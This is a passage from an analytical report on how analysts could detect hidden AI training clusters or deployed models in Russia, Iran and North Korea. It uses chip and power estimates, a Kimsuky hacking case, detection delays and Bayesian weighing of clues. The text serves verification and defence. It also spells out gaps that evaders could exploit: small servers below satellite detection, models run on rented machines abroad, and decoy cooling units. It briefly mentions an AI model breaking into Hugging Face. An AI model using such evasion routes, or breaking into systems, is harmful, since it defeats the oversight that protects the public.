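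Whistleblowers can report a site without the government's permission, though they may risk their lives. Scher suggests secure reporting channels, large rewards and asylum for the informant's family. The proposal is modeled on an American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud. That program pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. North Koreans working in China would be easier to reach than staff in Pyongyang. A small site employs few people, so it may have no one willing to talk.

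Secret intelligence is the method that depends least on a state's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100e. Its plan for finding smaller sites relies on domestic authorities working with inspectors, but in a closed state those authorities might be running the sites.

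Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000, because intelligence services don't publish their successes or failures. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, since chips and data centers are its only conspicuous inputs and it needs relatively few of them. Scher cites a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction for the methods such a search might use. The inquiry also found that some key reports about Iraq's weapons were unreliable, so secret sources can produce false positives too.

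Controlling the chip supply might be the most useful part of a US-Chinese agreement for dealing with Russia, Iran and North Korea, because it would not need their consent. None of them makes advanced AI chips in quantity, and many of their known supply routes pass through China. If China closed those routes, hidden capacity in the three countries would grow much more slowly. The agreement would not show where their existing chips are, however. Intelligence services could probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, but the best-documented group, the 7,984 H100s that reached Russia from India in 2024, is smaller than that even if all of them are in one building.

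## From a building to a running AI system

Even if analysts have found a data center in Russia and are sure it is full of AI chips, they still don't know who uses the chips or what the chips are computing. The harmful system they are looking for may be in another country.

### Tenants and workloads

A data center's tenant can be hard to identify even when nobody is hiding the tenant's identity. OpenAI rents its computing capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates how much OpenAI uses by starting from figures the company disclosed, such as 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024. A Russian or Iranian tenant may never publish such a figure.

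The workload is even harder to determine. Training a model and answering users' questions both keep the chips busy and hot, and an operator can switch a cluster from one to the other by starting different software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes technical ways to check a cluster's workload: security features in the chips that log their activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. All of them require the operator's cooperation or access to the building. The paper treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to these methods, and covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

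A finished AI model can also be moved out of the building, because it is data. Large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues. The files of Kimi K3, a leading model that anyone can download, take up 1,561 gigabytes. They fit on a two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second link could transfer them in about three and a half hours.

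In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in four of its servers. The model was ready for use eleven minutes after the software containers started, and running it cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. An operator who feared discovery in Tehran could have a copy running on rented machines abroad the same day.

Data Center Dynamics reports that Hyuk Kim, who warned about North Korean front companies renting cloud computing, recommends in the same study that national authorities work directly with cloud providers. This makes sense because a provider has the customer's payment details, the IP addresses the customer connects from and a record of which machines were busy.

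### The hardware for training and for running a model

OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). If each GPU drew as much power as an Nvidia B200, the run would have needed about 174 megawatts of IT power. The largest training run known by August 2026 drew over 100 megawatts, about twenty times as much as GPT-3 needed in 2020, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*.

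A state content to be a year or more behind could use fewer chips. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If the chips achieve 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is an assumption, repeating the Grok 4 run in nine months (2.37 × 10⁷ seconds) would take:

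5 × 10²⁶ / (2.37 × 10⁷ × 0.35 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 30,500 H100s

These would draw about 37 megawatts. The 7,984 H100s that reached Russia from India would take nearly three years to complete the same run, even if they were all in one cluster.

Running a finished model takes far less. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the easiest way to run it is on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, where it barely fits, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the developers' guide to vLLM, a program for serving models. *Kimi K3*, the guide to a competing program called SGLang, also gives setups with 16 H200s, 32 H100s or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards. The Huawei option matters for buyers who can't get American chips.

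In November 2026 the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has the same number of parameters, so it should need roughly the same hardware. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reported that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Open models do less well at hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. A hacking group with one good server could therefore have roughly the cyber capabilities that the leading companies had in the spring.

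"A thousand copies" can mean a thousand separate installations or, more usefully, a thousand agents working at the same time. One installation can serve many agents. In SGLang's tests, a B300 server handled 60 to 101 requests at once, depending on the settings, so 10 to 17 servers could handle a thousand. The tests used requests of about 9,000 tokens, so agents working through long documents would need more servers. The table allows about 14 kilowatts for each B300 server.

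| Task | Chips | IT power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrain GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 GPUs | About 174 MW, if they draw as much as B200s |
| Repeat the Grok 4 run in nine months | About 30,500 H100s | 37 MW |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 B300s, or 32 H100s | 14 kW, or 39 kW |
| Run a thousand Kimi K3 agents at once | 80 to 136 B300s | 140 to 240 kW |
| Run a thousand separate copies of Kimi K3 | 8,000 B300s | 14 MW |

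Only the two training runs and the thousand separate copies draw more than ten megawatts, the level at which satellite detection becomes plausible. The 998 Indian servers, split into groups of four, could run 249 copies of Kimi K3, each in a different place.

### Ten kilowatts from above

A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts:

8 × 0.7 kW × 1.74 ≈ 9.7 kW

A server with 640 gigabytes of memory draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as five electric kettles. That is a thousandth of the ten-megawatt limit and a fiftieth of the power of the smallest data centers that Clymer's classifier missed. The server is too small for Kimi K3, but it could hold a model with about a trillion parameters stored at four bits each.

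Ten kilowatts of heat spread over one Landsat thermal pixel is one watt per square metre, about a thousandth of full midday sunlight. SatVu's pixels are small enough that a single outdoor cooling unit might appear as a warm spot, but so might a restaurant's kitchen vent or an office air conditioner.

### The Kimsuky case

The South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, had been running language models on its own attack infrastructure. Genians published the report on August 10, 2026, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026).

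Genians had spent months tracking the group's command servers, the machines that send instructions to infected computers and collect stolen data. Logs on this infrastructure listed files left by three programs for running models locally:

- For Ollama, they listed a pair of key files that the program creates when it first starts. Someone had therefore run it, not just downloaded it.
- For GPT4All, they listed an installer, the program's folder and a database for its LocalDocs feature, which lets a model answer questions from the user's own documents.
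- For Msty, they listed an installer and the component that runs local models.

The logs also listed speech-recognition software, code libraries for building AI agents, and Korean web pages on how to use such tools. Genians found no large training datasets or newly trained models, and concluded that the group was still learning to use existing models in its attacks.

There is good evidence that someone used these programs, but little evidence of how well they worked. A LocalDocs database suggests that the operator tried to connect documents to a model. It doesn't show that stolen documents went into it, though Genians considers that a likely use. The files included libraries for Nvidia chips, which suggests that the operator intended to use a GPU but doesn't prove that the machine had one. Genians does not name the models, and all three programs can run small ones on an ordinary PC.

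Genians does not say where the machines were. One command address was in South Korea, where the group's targets often are, and the machine behind it may have been rented or hacked. A test file contained the address 172.16.11.141, which is in a private range that any office or home network can use. The manufacturer field in one log was "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets, but Genians warns that this alone can't establish the computer's maker or location.

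Alternatively, the models may have run on the operators' workstations instead of the command servers. The group tested its data-collecting malware on its own computers, and some of the logs contain its operators' keystrokes. The keystrokes helped identify the users because they included North Korean spellings that the writer kept even after correcting other mistakes. They also showed the operators translating questions into English for ChatGPT, so part of the group's AI work ran in an American company's data centers.

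Satellite images would have shown none of this, since the programs could have been on one computer in an apartment, without new construction or cooling. Routing data would not have changed either, because installing a program doesn't alter which networks announce which addresses. An internet-wide scan could have found Ollama only if the operator had left its port open to the internet.

A second Genians report, *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, analysed 13 malicious files from August 11 to 19. Some of the decoy documents shown to victims listed opencode, an AI coding agent, as their creator and contained unfilled placeholders such as "(temporary value)". This adds to the evidence from files that Kimsuky uses AI, but it doesn't show which model wrote the documents or where that model ran.

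### How fast each method works

| Method | Usual delay | Main cause of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing data | Minutes | Collectors publish changes in batches |
| Outage monitors | Minutes to hours | Staff have to check alerts |
| Internet-wide scans | Hours to months | Scanners visit unusual ports rarely |
| Satellite images | Days to weeks | The satellite has to pass over in clear weather |
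| Trade records | Months to years | Vendors, journalists and courts publish late |

The fast methods are useful for following an attack, and the slow ones for finding equipment that stays in one place. A harmful agent on rented machines could start, do damage and move before a satellite took a picture. Analysts have much more time to find a training cluster, because building it and completing a long training run can together take well over a year.

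Trade records may therefore reveal a training cluster before it finishes training, despite their delay, because the chips have to arrive before training starts. If the buyers of the Indian servers had taken three months to install them and then trained for nine, the shipments would have been reported before training ended. If someone had instead bought four servers to run a downloaded model, the model would already have been running by the time of the report.

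The clues that are fastest to check are usually delayed until the victim notices the attack and shares the log. An analyst can then look up the attacking address in seconds. By contrast, Genians needed months to reconstruct Kimsuky's tools.

### A large training cluster in Russia

An H100 cluster that could repeat the Grok 4 training run in nine months would need 37 megawatts of IT power, or about 52 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.4. Yandex and Cloud.ru have already announced sites with similar power capacity.

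The first clue would probably be a local press report about the building or its power supply, a request for a grid connection, or construction beside a power station. Electricity is scarce in Moscow, so a new 50-megawatt load there would be hard to hide.

Satellite images could then confirm the building's size and show when construction took place. The next step would be to look for chips. If the operator used B300 servers, it would need about 1,600, twenty times the 80 that Runli Tech advertised in October 2026. Deliveries on that scale could appear in the records of several trading partners. Job advertisements for engineers who maintain GPU clusters, or a court case involving a supplier, would provide separate evidence.

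Analysts would still not know whether the cluster's operator was training a model, serving one or renting out chips to many customers. The best public evidence of training is often the new model, released after training ends. Yandex and Sber both publish language models, but a military customer would not.

An analyst with good images and some purchase records might be 85% sure that the building is a large data center. If so, the chance that it is mainly for AI might be 65%, and if that is also true, the chance that it is training the model in question might be 40%. These are judgements, not measured rates, but multiplying them shows how quickly confidence falls:

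0.85 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 22%

The estimate would be lower for a cluster spread over rented halls in existing data centers, because no new building would appear and the landlord's name would be on all the public records.

### A system serving users or attacking from Iran

Here the first clue would come from the network. A victim's log might contain an Iranian IP address, or users might report a new chatbot. Analysts would identify the network within minutes from registry and routing data, and could measure response times from several cities to test whether the machine is really in or near Iran.

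But an agent has at least two parts, which can run on different machines. One is a program that connects to the victim, reads the replies and sends commands, and the other is the model, which decides what to do next. The Iranian address might belong to a small server that sends every query to a rented GPU cluster in Malaysia. The connection to the model would appear in that server's records and perhaps in a carrier's traffic data, but not in the victim's log.

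The most useful corroboration would be a copy of the agent's configuration, which normally contains the address of its model. Investigators might find one on a machine that the agent had taken over, much as Genians found its evidence on command servers. If the model belongs to a company such as OpenAI, the company can search its own logs, which is how the public learned which model had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody keeps such central logs for a downloaded model.

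An internet shutdown would be another test. But if the attack stopped along with the country's traffic, investigators still wouldn't know whether the shutdown had cut off the model, or the program that sends the commands, or only the person supervising them.

Investigators can open accounts on a chatbot with many users and time its replies to estimate where it runs, but variations in computing time would hide the few tens of milliseconds that separate Tehran from Frankfurt. Users may also see only the network address of a company that forwards traffic, such as Arvan.

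With repeated logs and consistent response times, an analyst could be perhaps 90% sure of the network used in an attack. Without a configuration file or a provider's records, the analyst might be no more than 50% sure that the model itself is in Iran. The probability that it is in any one building would usually be below 20%, unless the network has only one data center.

### A small isolated copy in North Korea

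Suppose a military unit has one server with eight B300 chips in a basement, and someone brought the model across the Chinese border on a disk. The server has no connection to any outside network. It draws 14 kilowatts from a supply that also runs lights, pumps and offices.

The first clue would probably come from a trader who mentions the server's sale, a defector who describes the room, or a log, like those in the Kimsuky case, that contains the name of an internal machine. Such evidence is unlikely to appear quickly, and a single anonymous account would not establish the type of hardware or the address.

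A seller's invoice with serial numbers could confirm that the server existed and had gone to a North Korean buyer. A second witness who had not spoken to the first could support the location. Images would help only to check details of a witness's account, such as which side of the building has a loading door. They couldn't confirm that a server was inside, and the lack of a visible cooling plant in a clear image wouldn't be evidence against one.

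Whether such a copy exists and where it is are separate questions. After the Genians reports, an analyst can be confident that people working for North Korea run language models on machines they control, but not that any of those models is as strong as Kimi K3 or that the machines are in North Korea. Without a witness or a document, the probability that a particular basement holds such a copy is barely higher than for any other building with electricity.

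### Combining clues about one site

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence about a candidate site. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(clue if it is an AI site) / P(clue if it is not)

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Investigators have a list of 100 industrial buildings and believe that exactly one is an AI data center. The percentages show how often each clue would appear at an AI data center and at one of the other buildings.

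| Evidence about one building | At an AI site | At another building | Factor | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | | | 1:99 | 1% |
| Images show a large cooling plant | 80% | 8% | 10 | 10:99 | 9% |
| Customs data show that the tenant imported AI servers | 30% | 2% | 15 | 150:99 | 60% |
| A job advertisement seeks a GPU engineer at that address | 20% | 4% | 5 | 750:99 | 88% |

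Together, the three clues raise the probability from 1% to 88%, because they come from separate sources (a satellite, a customs office and an employer) and an ordinary factory is unlikely to produce all three by chance. The customs record is the strongest clue, but by itself it would raise the probability to only 13%.

Suppose that investigators have only the customs record, but read about it in a newspaper, in a think tank's report that cites the newspaper and in a sanctions notice that relies on the same shipment. If they count it three times, they multiply the odds by 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 and get a probability of 97%. The correct answer is still 13%, because if the record is wrong, all three accounts are wrong too. Investigators could easily have made this mistake with the English-language stories about North Korea's "RTX 2700" card.

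Clues from separate sources can also overlap. Suppose a thermal image shows the building is warm at night, which is true of 75% of AI sites and 25% of other buildings. An analyst who treats this clue as independent of the earlier ones would triple the odds, raising the probability from 88% to 96%. But a factory with a large cooling plant also gives off heat at night. If 60% of such factories are warm at night, the correct factor is 75/60, or 1.25, and the probability rises only to 90%.

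Analysts can guard against both errors by tracing each claim to its original source and asking whether a single innocent cause could explain several clues. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. They work well because the operator doesn't produce them, though an operator can still influence what they show, for example by putting cooling units on an empty building.

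### The cost of naming the wrong site

How sure an analyst should be depends on what happens next. If acting against the wrong site is W times as harmful as leaving the right one alone, action makes sense only when the probability is above:

W / (W + 1)

Ordering another satellite image does almost no harm, so a 1% probability that the site is the right one may be enough to justify it. For an airstrike or a cyberattack, the threshold is 95% if hitting the wrong site is 19 times as bad as missing the right one. In the example above, an analyst who treated the thermal image as independent evidence would have calculated 96% and passed this threshold, but the correct figure is 90%, which is too low.

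The people harmed may have no connection to the system. Cutting the power to a commercial data center in Moscow would take every tenant offline, perhaps including clinics and payment services. In the Kimsuky case, someone who treated the command address as the system's location would have blamed a network in South Korea.

A public mistake also makes the next warning easier to dismiss. American officials had to explain the empty tunnels at Kumch'ang-ni. A government accused of hiding an AI cluster in what turned out to be a cold-storage warehouse would have good reason to invite journalists to film inside. Anyone running a real hidden cluster would also learn which clues investigators follow.

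Private inquiries have fewer drawbacks than naming someone publicly. Investigators can first ask a foreign cloud company to check an account, or a hosting company to preserve its logs. This is much easier in Malaysia or Germany than in Russia, Iran or North Korea. One risk is that an employee may warn the customer.

Publicly naming the right site can also fail, because the operator can read about it and start another copy of the system elsewhere within hours. If the first building then appears to shut down, investigators cannot tell from outside whether the system has stopped or moved.
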